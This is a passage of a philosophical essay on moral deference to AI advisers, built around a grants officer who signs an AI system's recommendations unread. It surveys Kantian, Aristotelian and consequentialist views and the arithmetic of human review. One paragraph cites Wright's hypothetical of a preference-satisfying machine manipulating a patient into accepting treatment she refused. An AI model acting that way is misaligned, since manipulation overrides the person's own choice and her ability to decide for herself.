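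Wolff recognised that people give up their autonomy to different extents. They may do so on a single question or a type of question, for a limited time or for life, and they may refuse to give it up over certain acts, such as killing. The officer has given up hers on one type of question during working hours, while Miller offered to do so on everything a mayor decides. Wolff also wondered whether it is ever reasonable to keep all of one's autonomy in a world full of technical expertise. That doubt is hard to reconcile with his claim that autonomy is a person's primary obligation. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz later replied that obeying an authority can be the best way to act on one's own reasons.

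### Bearing the moral weight

Wolff was concerned with the person who lets someone else decide, while Susienka's argument about dignity also covers the people the decision is about. Susienka starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people can claim simply because they are human moral agents. A judge who endorses a prison sentence rather than merely reporting it shows the defendant this respect by treating him as her moral equal and taking responsibility for the decision. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system can't bear it for the judge, because it isn't conscious of itself and doesn't share human vulnerability.

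She adds that AI systems work from statistics about large numbers of people, so a defendant may be judged by his postcode or his parents' conduct. She argues that he deserves a judgement about his own case. Someone might reply that a system that handles every defendant the same way treats them as equals. Susienka answers that a court could treat everyone alike without recognising any of them.

The same argument applies to doctors because they have a duty of care to their patients. With citizens, Susienka worries more about what happens to those who hand over their decisions. She imagines AI systems that work out people's interests from their data and act on their behalf, and she expects that people would gradually stop feeling responsible for their society. She borrows the term "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies start to break down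 when people lose this sense of responsibility.

Judges can lose something similar. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who held that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. One of her examples is a person who refused to comply with the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to return people who had escaped from slavery. A system could have predicted very accurately how courts would apply that law without giving a judge any reason to ask whether she should apply it.

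The argument assumes that human decision-makers bear the weight of their decisions when they decide for themselves. A judge who rushes through sixty cases in a morning may not, and her defendants would lose little recognition if a system replaced her. If Susienka is right about what defendants deserve, the judge must pay attention to their cases as well as sign the rulings. A defendant might also prefer a more accurate verdict to some of that recognition. Susienka accepts part of this. She would let people choose an AI judge if, for example, human judges had treated them with bias, and she allows that an AI decision may sometimes be the best option overall. Her argument is only partly Kantian. Kant based human dignity on the capacity to give oneself the moral law, whereas much of her case rests on shared vulnerability and on Dewey's account of democracy.

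### What a Kantian may ask a machine

Kant blamed people for laziness and cowardice, but asking a question is neither lazy nor cowardly. It is hard to defend his including the doctor in the list of guardians. *Kant on Enlightenment* calls the implied ban on relying on such experts too drastic, but finds a stronger case against handing over one's conscience. Kant allowed people to rely on testimony about empirical matters. For instance, a person can know from letters that a great man has died if the local authorities confirm it by announcing his burial and his will. He did not extend this to matters that people can settle by reason alone, which for him included morality.

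The officer may therefore rely on the system for what roofers charge. She still has to be careful about what she believes, since Cohen argues in *Kant on Epistemic Autonomy* that Kant's demand for autonomy applies to belief as well as action. She needs at least some reason to think the system's prices are accurate.

Keeping to the facts can be difficult, however. Susienka describes a bank designing a system to assess creditworthiness. If the bank mainly wants to avoid bad loans, the system will turn away some people who would have repaid, and its ratings will reflect that choice. If the officer's system labels the youth club "high risk", she may think she has only learned a fact, when she has also accepted somebody's view about which mistakes are worse. Susienka also cites COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It was meant to be one source of information among several,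 but she reports that it has often been the only one.

A Kantian can also use an AI system as a critic. Kant's rules for gaining wisdom included thinking for oneself and thinking oneself into the place of every other person, and he valued other people's opinions as a corrective to private bias. The officer could decide against the food bank and then ask the system for the best case the food bank's manager could make. This may leave her unsure how far to give way if the system still disagrees. *Kant on Enlightenment* finds the same difficulty in Kant, because he advises people both to think for themselves, which favours standing firm, and to consider other people's views, which favours compromise.

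Kant also approved of following formulas mechanically, provided that a person has thought them through first. The officer could decide how heavily to weigh poverty against durability and have the system apply her rule to all forty applications. She would then know what the system was doing and why, which she doesn't now. But she would have to re-examine the rule when it gave a strange result, or it would become one of the dogmas that Kant called the ball and chain of immaturity.

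Recommendations about what is right are the hardest case. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a hypothetical man, Theodore, who has a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice immediately. It contrasts him with users who follow such advice only after considering its justification. A Kantian can approve of those users, because they treat the advice as an argument, but not of Theodore. According to *AI as IA*, the same considerations about autonomy apply whether the adviser is a human or a machine, and Kant's example of the pastor suggests that he would have agreed.

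The design of the adviser matters too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that learn people's preferences and help satisfy them. Wright considers a patient who knows a treatment would do her good but refuses it because she fears the pain. A machine designed only to satisfy her preferences over her whole life might manipulate her into having the treatment. Wright wants a machine that first respects her refusal and only then helps her overcome her fear.

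A Kantian can't permit using a system to get rid of responsibility. *Kant on Enlightenment* recounts that Kant, in his *Anthropology*, noticed that some people follow the formulas of holy men partly so that they can blame someone else when they do wrong. He replied that a clergyman can't take over responsibility for what another person does. The same book has a story about a scholar who was reading when a servant screamed that one of the rooms was on fire, and who answered that such things were his wife's concern.

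## The virtue-ethical case: following is not the same as being good

While a Kantian asks whether the grants officer acts on a principle of her own, a virtue ethicist asks what sort of person she is and what sort the job is making her. The debate goes back to a puzzle that Aristotle raised about his own view in *The Nicomachean Ethics*. He held that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building, but anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already.

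Aristotle observed that a man can produce a correct sentence by luck or "at the suggestion of another" without being a grammarian. To be one, he must produce it from his own knowledge of grammar. Virtue, he thought, requires more than knowledge. A well-made table is good whatever the carpenter had in mind, but a person acts justly only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and settled character.

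When the officer approves the £8,000 for the youth club's roof, she knows she is approving a payment but hardly knows what for. She chooses it because the system recommended it. Her signing is steady, but that doesn't amount to a settled character. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*, the Greek word *hexis*, often translated as "habit", means an active condition that a person has to keep up, and mindless routine doesn't qualify. If the grant is a good one, she has done what a just person would do, but not in the way a just person would do it.

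A consequentialist may think that a grant, like a table, can be judged without asking what its maker was thinking. The club needs a roof, and the roof will keep the rain out whatever the officer had in mind. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, answer this kind of objection with a comparison to chess. The goal of chess, winning, is external to the player, and someone can be good at chess without being good at anything else. In virtue ethics, they argue, the moral good is inseparable from the agent and concerns her as a whole. A grant is both a payment with effects and something the officer does. Aristotle's conditions apply to what she does, so they can't show that the applicants have lost anything.

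### Why not obey the wise?

Later in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considered an objection that could also be used to argue for following AI advice. People who want to be healthy do what the doctor tells them rather than study medicine. So why should someone who wants to act well acquire practical wisdom, when she could obey people who have it?

Aristotle replied that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of a part of the soul. He added that wisdom does produce happiness, in the way that health, rather than medicine, makes a person healthy. He offered this answer for both practical and philosophical wisdom but spelled it out only for the philosophical kind. A doctor can give a patient medicine, but nobody can exercise another person's wisdom for them, and exercising one's own wisdom is part of living well.

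Aristotle also pointed out that some people do everything the law requires but do it unwillingly or in ignorance, and we don't call them just. To be good, a person has to choose good acts for their own sake, which takes practical wisdom as well as good intentions. Virtue gives her the right aim, and practical wisdom lets her work out how to achieve it. He distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve any aim, good or bad. The grants system is clever in this sense, since it could serve whatever aims the foundation gave it. The officer may be kind, but Aristotle compared good dispositions without judgement to a strong body that can't see, which falls all the harder when it stumbles.

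Aristotle's answer to the doctor comparison depends on a view about what people should want. If the officer wanted only well-spent grants, obeying a good adviser would be enough, just as it is for the patient. Aristotle thought she should also want to judge well herself. This claim concerns her own good, and the manager of the food bank may reasonably wonder why the applicants should be worse off for the sake of it.

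Aristotle recommended listening to what experienced and older people say, even when they can't prove it, no less than to demonstrations, because experience has given them an eye for practical matters. He also distinguished practical wisdom, which issues commands, from understanding, which judges soundly what somebody else says about a practical matter. An officer who reads the recommendations and picks out the bad ones is using understanding in this sense, while one who reads only the last line uses neither understanding nor practical wisdom.

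### Google Morals

Howell designed his imaginary app to rule out the easy explanations of what is wrong with it. He assumed that moral questions have objectively true answers and that some people know them. He also considered a man with moral amnesia who learns that he used to think abortion was wrong and readopts the belief on that basis. This seems odd, even though the man is deferring only to himself and would be right to do so if he had forgotten his wife's name.

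One explanation for the trouble with moral deference is that people can't tell which moral advisers are reliable. Howell replied that they can't check the record of most scientists either, and that someone could test an adviser on moral questions she can answer before trusting it on others. The importance of moral questions doesn't explain the trouble, since some are trivial, such as whether it is wrong to burp at the table, and some non-moral questions are important, such as how strong the rivets in an aeroplane's wing are. Disagreement about morality doesn't explain it either. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, and deferring about that would be, if anything, more worrying than deferring about a controversial question.

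He took more seriously the idea that people who defer may know what is right but don't understand why. He tested it on a cast of invented characters:

- Sam has written one dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. He asks the app which view is true and then applies it expertly.
- Urkel has a complete moral theory but no moral intuitions, so he has to ask the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad.
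- Alastair reasons from his own intuitions and defends his conclusions brilliantly, but a subtle mistake has led him to the wrong view.
- Ursula can't explain much and leaves the reasons to others. She reliably does the right thing, though, and feels as she should about it.

Sam and Urkel can explain the right verdict as well as anyone, but something is still missing, particularly in Urkel. Alastair lacks understanding because his belief is false, and nobody can understand why a false claim is true, but he doesn't have the failing of people who defer. Ursula also lacks understanding, but Howell still found her admirable. He concluded that understanding matters but can't fully explain what is wrong with deferring.

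Howell also considered whether people who defer are at fault because they aren't doing their job. A surgeon who relies on a medical textbook isn't much of a surgeon, even if he uses it flawlessly. Howell compared him with Gary the Googler, who distrusts his own judgement, looks up every moral question and does what the app says. If being a moral agent were a job, Gary could say he never signed up for it and resign. Nobody would complain about a surgeon who resigned, but Gary would still seem to be at fault, so Howell looked for another explanation. The explanation he rejected for people in general fits the grants officer rather well, though, because she did sign up for her job.

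Howell describes a virtue as a lasting feature of the whole person, in which her actions, feelings and beliefs support each other. A generous woman gives, is glad to give and notices when someone needs help. Beliefs she holds only on somebody else's word tend to stay isolated from her actions, feelings and other beliefs.

Deference can reveal that a person already lacked a virtue. Someone who doesn't know the way from New York to Boston is only missing a piece of knowledge, but someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad probably lacks the feelings most people have about it. Deference also bypasses the virtues a person does have. Gary's conduct shows that he wants to do right and is good at looking things up, but it doesn't show honesty or kindness, even when he tells the truth or helps a neighbour.

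The effects can also last. You may believe an expert who tells you that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still have no wish to hear it. Likewise, a person can learn from an app that she should give to the poor and still resent giving. She may not notice that her new belief conflicts with others she holds, and she won't know how far to extend it. Howell added that such people are hard to trust, because their praise and blame will seem random to everyone else.

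He conceded that young children have to defer and that sociopaths often should. He also conceded that if an ordinary adult can't find out for herself what is right without great difficulty, perhaps she should almost always defer, since otherwise she is likely to do something wrong. He claimed only that, other things being equal, it would have been better if she had seen for herself what was right. He therefore located the fault in the person, not in the act of deferring.

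Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, doubts that deference must leave beliefs isolated. Someone who learns from a friend that she should help the needy may find that this fits everything else she thinks, and she may start to care about it. Intuitions can be isolated too, as when someone just sees that stem cell research is all right and thinks no more about it. Howell could accept all this, because on his definition a person is no longer deferring once her belief rests on her own values and feelings. But then deferring for a while might be a good way to acquire a virtue.

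### Signing without believing

The officer is better off than Gary in one respect, because she defers mostly in action and not in belief. She hasn't adopted borrowed convictions, and she still has her own views about theatres and food banks, even though she doesn't use them. Similarly, a court interpreter can spend all day translating testimony she thinks is false without becoming any less honest.

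But a court doesn't want its interpreter to judge the testimony, while the foundation gave the officer the authority to judge applications. Howell's point about bypassing character applies more strongly to the officer than to Gary, who at least thinks he is doing the right thing. Her decision to pay for the roof is even less connected to anything she thinks or feels about the people who will sit under it.

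Aristotle's conditions fill a gap in Howell's argument here because they concern acts and choices and don't require a borrowed belief. Aristotle also thought that practice can make people worse, just as playing the lyre produces bad lyre players as well as good ones. By the same reasoning, the officer who leaves forty files a month unread is practicing not looking, and this can affect her even if she believes none of the recommendations. But Aristotle supported this view with analogies to crafts, which don't establish that a habit formed at a desk will change how she treats her friends.

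### An application the system has not rated

Hills explains understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can get from the reasons to the verdict and from the verdict back to the reasons, and she can do the same in new cases that are similar but not identical. A friend can pass on a fact by stating it, but usually can't pass on an ability, such as swimming, just by describing it.

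Suppose the system was right about the youth club because, although the village is mostly well off, the teenagers who use the club come from its poorest streets and have nowhere else to go in the evening. Then the system breaks down on a Friday, and the officer has to answer a scout troop that wants £8,000 for a boiler. The troop meets in another prosperous village, in a hall about as old as the club's, but the scouts' parents have cars, and the troop can use a warm school gym across the road for free.

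The officer knows that the roof was a good use of the money because a reliable system recommended it, but that tells her very little about whether to fund the boiler. The two applications are alike in most ways, and she can't tell which similarities matter. If she follows the precedent, she will probably fund the boiler too. A colleague who understands why the roof deserved the money will ask where the scouts could meet if the hall stayed cold, and will find that they could meet elsewhere.

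Hills thinks that a person can know a reason, in the sense of being able to repeat it, and still be unable to use it. If the officer had read the system's paragraph of reasons, she could have repeated that the teenagers had nowhere else to go. But the next file might come from a lunch club for pensioners in a hamlet with no bus. Its members are stranded in much the same way as the teenagers, and the officer won't see this if all she has learned is a sentence about teenagers.

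Hills takes a similar case from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is sincerely opposed to sexism but can recognise only blatant examples. Women sometimes explain to him why a subtler remark is sexist, but he still can't recognise the next one. Jones concluded that Peter should take their word for it. His case supports Hills's view that explanations don't always produce understanding, but it also shows that people who lack it may have good reason to defer.

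Like the Kantians, Hills thinks a right act has moral worth only if the person responds to what makes it right. So when a shopkeeper gives the right change only because somebody told him to, his act has no moral worth, even if his motives are better than those of a shopkeeper who fears losing customers. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one.

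Howell disagreed about acting for the right reason. He imagined Sally and Bobby, who both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, which is the right reason wherever she learned it. The distinction seems sound, but it doesn't help the officer, because if someone asked why she had approved the roof, she could only answer, like Bobby, that she was told to.

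Philosophers also dispute whether understanding is distinct from knowledge. Howell suspected that anyone who truly knows why an act is right already has most of Hills's abilities. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that her account is too narrow, partly because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A woman who used to run a youth club might see at once that the scouts will manage, without being able to say how she knows. The officer lacks moral understanding on this view too, since on Friday she can't tell a good grant from a bad one.

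None of this is a reason to ignore the system. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony yields knowledge at best, but denies that anyone would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. That seems right. The officer would be wiser on Friday if she had spent the year reading the recommendations and then asking whether they were correct, but not if she had refused to look at them.

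### Moral deskilling

A year of signing may also leave her worse at judging than when she started. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) presents her argument that acting well takes effort to interpret a situation and attention to what matters in it. On this view, if a device does the interpreting, people stop practising these skills and gradually lose them.

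Landes and colleagues compare this with drivers who rely on satellite navigation and lose their sense of direction. The drivers may not mind, because a sense of direction is only useful for getting somewhere, and they may get better at something else. Vallor held that moral skill is valuable in itself. On this view, if the officer loses her moral skill and uses the time she saves to become a superb cook, the cooking doesn't make up for the loss. Vallor thought people would be "diminished as creatures" if they were helpless to act justly without their devices.

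The argument combines a prediction with a claim about value. Experiments can test whether people's judgement declines when they follow AI advice, but they can't settle how much that would matter if the advice were always available. The prediction also assumes that the officer had some skill to lose, but a trainee who has followed the system since her first day may never acquire any.

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman make a related argument that doesn't depend on anyone's skills fading. As Yang (2026) describes it in *Against Moral Deference*, they start by asking whether there would be anything left to worry about if AI decisions became fairer than typical human ones. They answer that people would still lose opportunities to exercise practical wisdom. Yang reconstructs their reasoning from Aristotle. The use of reason is distinctive of human beings, and practical wisdom is a crucial part of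 using it well. Human happiness consists in actively using reason well, not merely in being able to. So when AI systems take over hiring, lending and the allocation of resources, people lose some of the activity that a good life is made of, even if every decision improves.

This seems to apply directly to the officer, who allocates resources for a living, but Aristotle's argument doesn't specify where she has to use her practical wisdom. She may need much more of it to look after an ageing father than to choose between a roof and a theatre tour. To show that her life is going badly, Eisikovits and Feldman would also need to argue that nothing else can replace her work as a place to use practical wisdom, or that if she stops using her judgment at work, she will stop using it elsewhere.

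### Advisers that make people think

Yang, a philosophy student at Vanderbilt University, argues that even very advanced machines needn't undermine practical wisdom. He writes about artificial moral agents, hypothetical systems that would choose their own ethical standards and act on them in unfamiliar situations without human intervention. Aristotle held people responsible for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. Yang allows that a machine might one day control its choices well enough to act voluntarily. But he thinks knowing what matters in a situation requires feelings such as pity and shame, which a machine without consciousness wouldn't have. Because the machine couldn't bear responsibility, people would remain responsible for whatever it recommended, and this would give them a strong reason to keep thinking.

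If they did, Yang argues, the machine could make them wiser. A hospital committee that allocates organs could use the machine to compile medical records and calculate the odds of survival, and spend its time on how to weigh length of life against quality. When the machine's recommendation differed from the committee's, the members would have to work out which was right and would learn something either way. Yang builds on a distinction by Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku between deferring to an adviser and heeding one. Heeding means considering the advice carefully and still deciding for oneself.

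But the grants officer is already responsible for every grant, and she still doesn't read the files. Being responsible gives her a reason to think, which she ignores. Yang discusses this problem with the philosopher Albert Borgmann's example of someone who comes home tired, knows that a walk would be refreshing, and settles into an armchair with a beer and the television. Yang replies that people will make the effort in moral decisions because the stakes are often higher. That may be true of organ transplants, but hardly anyone will ever find out that a grants officer should have funded the food bank.

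Disagreement with the system will teach her something only if she forms her own view first. When she starts with the recommendation on the last line of the file, she has no view of her own to compare it with. The foundation could easily fix this by hiding each recommendation until she has entered her own.

Yang also warns that errors accumulate. A machine that makes each judgement correctly 95% of the time has about a 77% chance of getting five in a row right, and less than 60% for ten. The arithmetic is correct if the errors are independent, but the same calculation gives people much worse odds. An officer who is right 70% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting five in a row right.

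Landes and colleagues put more weight on design than on responsibility. They start from an example in which Rahij can either tell Sonja that it is raining, so that she takes his word for it, or point at the window so that she sees for herself. An authority machine tells its users what to do, such as to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza. The wording matters less than how people take it, since "are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as a command, and a blunt assertion can start someone thinking. An adviser inspires people if they treat its output as something to think through.

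Such an adviser doesn't need to be a moral expert. In another example, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back to her draft, and she realises she did get them wrong. Rahij had no authority for her to rely on. But an adviser that nobody took seriously would be useless, so designers have to make it credible enough that people engage with it, but not so impressive that they simply obey it.

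Landes and colleagues think that an adviser that applies values entered in advance will still encourage deference, because the user may feel that her moral work is done once she has set it up. This is a problem for the Kantian officer who decides how to weigh poverty against durability and lets the system apply her rule. They prefer a Socratic adviser, a design proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers that questions its users. Instead of recommending the roof, it might ask the grants officer where the teenagers would go if the club closed, and whether she would give the same answer about the food bank's customers. A year of such questions would probably prepare her to cope on Friday.

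She would also take much longer to get through forty files, and the foundation may have bought the system to save time. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that what people learn through inspiration is limited by their own patience, knowledge and abilities. They aim to improve the user and set aside whether she ends up doing the right thing. Suppose that a Socratic adviser raises the officer from seven good decisions in ten to eight, while a system that told her what to do would get nine right. Using the adviser would then mean that some applicants get worse decisions so that she can learn.

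### The act, the person and the life

Hardly anyone in this debate would tell the officer to refuse the youth club its grant. In many cases Howell finds nothing wrong with deferring, and Hills would say that awarding the grant was right but lacked moral worth. So if there is a fault, it isn't that she signed this recommendation.

Signing the system's decision also reveals little about an officer's character, because people defer for different reasons. A new officer might follow the system while she learns the work, much as an apprentice builder follows a master. Another might know that she has a weakness for theatres and use the system to correct it, which shows some honesty about herself. Hills similarly points out that a temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to do the same.

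Virtue may even require deference. A generous officer cares more about whether the food bank's customers eat than about working out herself how to feed them. If the system is better at working that out, her generosity gives her a reason to follow it, and a virtue ethicist can hardly blame her for doing so. David Enoch defends moral deference on similar grounds, arguing that it can reduce the risk of wronging other people. But a generous person would also be curious about where the money went and would open a file now and then to find out, so the officer's indifference counts against her more than signing off on the system's decisions does.

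Her neglect may also matter to other people. Landes and colleagues cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that everyone has a duty to use their own moral reasoning, because communities discover their moral mistakes together. Anyone who always defers free-rides on the people who do the thinking. One officer who signs everything does little damage this way, but if every foundation in the country used the same system and every officer signed, the system might undervalue small theatres for years before anybody noticed.

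The virtue-ethical case is strongest against someone who follows an algorithm's decisions all their life, since a virtue is a feature of the whole person and shows over years. It applies fully to anyone who keeps Victor Miller's pledge to defer every decision to an AI system. Even such a person couldn't defer about everything, as Howell remarks about Gary. Deciding to defer is itself a moral decision, and they would have to recognise a moral question before they could ask it. The case against the grants officer is much weaker if she still thinks for herself when her daughter is in trouble at school, and stronger if she asks a chatbot about that too and does whatever it recommends.

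## The consequentialist reply that results for others come first

Kantians and virtue ethicists worry mostly about the grants officer. A consequentialist starts with the applicants and asks how many of them lose out if the officer decides for herself.

Suppose, as before, that the system gets 90 applications in a hundred right and the officer would get 70. At forty applications a month, she would make about eight more mistakes a month by deciding for herself. One might be refusing a lunch club for pensioners, which then closes because it can't repair its van. The officer could truthfully tell the organiser that she knew of a better way to decide but preferred to make up her own mind, though the organiser is unlikely to find that a good reason for the refusal.

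It matters who bears the consequences of a preference for deciding without an algorithm. If a man plans a walking holiday without an app and gets lost in the rain, he is the one who suffers. When the officer decides for herself, she gets whatever is valuable about doing so, but the pensioners miss lunch because of a choice they never agreed to.

Hospitals let trainee surgeons perform operations that a senior colleague would do better because future patients will need surgeons. This justification also rests on results for other people. A surgeon who refused to use a safer machine for thirty years because she liked the feeling of operating herself couldn't justify her choice that way.

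The officer might insist that moral questions are different and that nobody else's opinion should affect her answers. In *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, Nguyen (2010) calls this attitude moral self-sufficiency and replies that moral judgement is as fallible as any other thinking. If she checks her arithmetic with a calculator, she has a similar reason to check her view of who needs the money most.

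Advocates of artificial moral advisers often make this reply. According to Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, these advocates tend to emphasise better consequences and more reliable decisions, and one proposal would have AI take over moral decision-making completely. The reply is much weaker when a choice mainly affects the person making it, such as whether to train as an architect.

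### Moral self-indulgence

The reply can also become a criticism of the officer's character. If she knows that the system chooses better and overrides it to keep her decisions her own, she seems to care more about what sort of person she is than about the pensioners. Philosophers call this moral self-indulgence, and Jonathan Glover called it a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. The charge is especially awkward for a virtue ethicist, because self-absorption is a vice.

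Bernard Williams, who had complained that utilitarianism turns a person into a channel for everyone's projects, later answered the charge of moral self-indulgence in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He accepted that people can really face choices like Jim's, who can prevent several deaths only by killing someone, and he called it a cop-out to assume that the killing would never have the promised effect. By the same standard, a defender of the robot objection can't answer the consequentialist just by saying that AI systems make mistakes, because the example already allows for ten mistakes in every hundred.

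Williams argued that the charge must mean more than that someone went against utilitarian advice, or it would only restate the disagreement. The charge is about motive: the person cares less about others than about himself as someone who cares about them. A man may do something foolish because he loves Isolde or because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan, and only the second motive fits the charge. Utilitarians can have this fault too. Williams imagined a man who abandons someone who depends on him for the sake of the general welfare, but who cares mainly about his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian.

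A generous person thinks about what other people need. Williams suggested that she starts from something like "I want to help", not from the premise that she is generous. He thought that integrity isn't a motive at all. A person shows integrity by acting on what she cares about most deeply, and needn't think about her integrity to do so. When a man refuses to shoot and says that the killing won't happen "through me", we can't tell from his words whether he is afraid of dirtying his hands or has a much better reason.

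So two officers who override the same recommendation may deserve to be judged differently. One has visited the lunch club and thinks the system has underestimated how lonely its members are. She may be wrong, and another applicant may lose out as a result, but she isn't self-indulgent. The charge of self-indulgence does fit the other officer, who wants to feel that the grants are hers.

This is a difficulty for the robot objection, because the second officer's reason comes from it. According to the objection, she is losing authorship of her decisions. If she starts reading the files to avoid being an executor, she is thinking about herself, which is what Williams found suspect. The objection works better as an onlooker's judgement. Someone else can think that an officer who is curious about the applicants has a better working life than one who never opens a file, even if the curious officer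 has never thought about it.

Williams also thought it was relevant who suffers the consequences. A man who gets himself killed doing what he believes is his duty may be rash, but he is hardly self-indulgent. It would be similarly hard to accuse an officer of self-indulgence if she let the system award the grants and then stayed late, unpaid, to work through the files and improve her judgement.

### The duty not to risk wronging people

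Non-consequentialists can also think that the officer should follow a better adviser. In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Following someone who is more likely to be right about a moral question can therefore be admirable, and sometimes morally required.

In Enoch's main example, which Covaci (2019) discusses in her thesis *Against Moral Deference*, he has to vote on whether to fund a war. His friend Alon usually judges such matters correctly, and Enoch always ends up agreeing with him. This time Enoch disagrees and has to vote before he can change his mind. He thinks that neither preserving his autonomy nor developing his moral understanding is worth the higher risk of wronging people that comes with voting on his own judgement. He also thinks that anyone who took that risk to develop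 her moral understanding would show that she had little of it.

Enoch's argument isn't consequentialist, because it leaves open what makes an act wrong. The duty he proposes concerns the agent's own risk of doing wrong, and the wrong might be breaking a promise or killing one innocent man to save nineteen others. A Kantian who believes that Jim must not shoot could accept this duty and then defer to someone who knew better than she did when killing is forbidden.

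To a consequentialist, every badly spent pound counts, but Enoch's duty applies only if a mistake would wrong somebody. The foundation may owe the lunch club a fair hearing without owing it any money, so his argument applies more strongly to a judge or a member of parliament than to the grants officer. It still fits her work well in another respect. Covaci notes that Enoch is mainly concerned with acting on another person's judgement, not with believing it, and the officer routinely acts on judgements without believing them.

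Enoch agrees with the critics that something seems fishy about moral deference, and explains this in terms of emotion. A decent person is horrified by cruelty itself, while someone who has only been told that an act is wrong can disapprove of it as "whatever is wrong here", which is a much thinner feeling.

Covaci argues that defences like Enoch's don't refute the critics, since deferring can be right on balance and still be bad in one respect. She thinks a single case may do no harm, but someone who keeps deferring doesn't exercise or develop her capacity for practical deliberation. This is close to the weak conclusion of the robot objection, applied to a habit, and the officer has plainly formed that habit. But it doesn't show that the officer should stop deferring. Enoch can admit that the habit is bad for her in this respect and still think that the risk to other people matters more.

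Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, denies that there is even this much wrong with accepting moral advice. In his example, a poor cousin needs somewhere to stay while attending a job interview. Sreenivasan's flat is tiny, and he doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. He asks Gina, who he knows is a model of generosity, and accepts her answer that a friend's couch is perfectly good. He doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. But he defers on only one question, has no view of his own and has excellent evidence that Gina is reliable. If he asked her about every guest for thirty years, that might seem like a fault in him.

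### What makes an act right and how to choose one

Consequentialists separate the criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from the decision procedure, which is how a person should choose. This is their answer to the worry that consequentialism would be exhausting because everyone would have to calculate the effects of every act. Similarly, a night's sleep is good if the sleeper wakes up rested, but lying awake to check how rested one feels is a poor way to achieve that.

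R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction in a 1971 article on act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. He argued that the theory explains what makes acts right and needn't include a method for making decisions. In 1984 Peter Railton described a consequentialist who wants to live the life with the best results but isn't committed to any particular way of making decisions. Railton's character Juan takes an extra trip to see his wife because she is feeling low, though the fare might do more good if he gave it to charity. A man who always stopped to work that out might be a worse husband and do less good over his life.

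The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare made a similar distinction between two levels of moral thinking. He introduced it in 1963 and developed it fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), according to the profile *Richard M Hare*. He imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, the archangel sees all the consequences of every option at once and picks the best, so it needs no rules of thumb. Human beings often have to act without much time or perfect knowledge, as a review of *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books explains. They therefore rely on rough principles, such as keeping promises, and use critical thinking to decide which principles to have.

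This makes room for the officer's own judgement. She can be a good consequentialist without calculating anything, as long as her experience and habits lead to good grants. But consequentialists judge a decision procedure by its results, so if following the system produces better grants than using her judgement, they have to recommend following the system. That she would be following it unthinkingly is no objection, because people keep most of their promises unthinkingly too.

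"Follow the system" can be a better rough principle than "trust your instincts" even if the system is imperfect. Like any rough principle, it will sometimes give the wrong answer, and somebody has to keep checking whether it still works.

Williams doubted that people could keep the two questions so far apart. He argued that a way of thinking takes up room in a person's mind, and that some ways of thinking are incompatible with some sorts of character. Someone who is truly generous or affectionate won't drop these feelings whenever a calculation goes against them. A utilitarian who wants the world to contain such people must therefore want some people to sometimes give the wrong answer when they ask what is right to do. Williams thought this was a serious difficulty for utilitarianism.

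The grants office has a version of this problem. An officer who cares about the pensioners will find it hard to sign a refusal that rests on one line at the bottom of a file. The foundation might get better results from someone who doesn't care. A consequentialist could accept that and hope for warmer people in nursing and teaching. But it isn't obvious that the officer can stop caring at work every day and start again when she goes home.

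### When checking makes things worse

One compromise is to have the officer review the system's recommendations. Whether this helps the applicants depends on how often she overrides correct ones.

Suppose again that there are a hundred applications, each of which should be either funded or refused, and that the system decides 90 correctly and 10 incorrectly. The officer corrects half of its errors, which adds 5 right decisions, but also overturns one in ten of its right decisions, which removes 9. That leaves 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 right decisions. This is much better than the 70 she would get right alone, but the applicants would have done better still if she had signed all the system's decisions without reading them.

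If she wrongly overturns only one in twenty right answers, she loses 4.5 of them on average and the total rises to 90.5. She breaks even if she overturns 5 of the 90 right answers, or one in eighteen, because that cancels out the 5 errors she corrects.

More generally, if she catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the right answers, the total is 90 + 10*c* − 90*w*. Reviewing helps only if *w* is less than a ninth of *c*, so even an officer who caught every error would have to overturn fewer than one in nine of the right answers.

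A more accurate system is harder to improve by reviewing its decisions. If it got 99 out of 100 cases right and she still caught half its errors, she would improve the results only if she wrongly overturned fewer than about one right answer in two hundred, and few people are that careful when they are tired.

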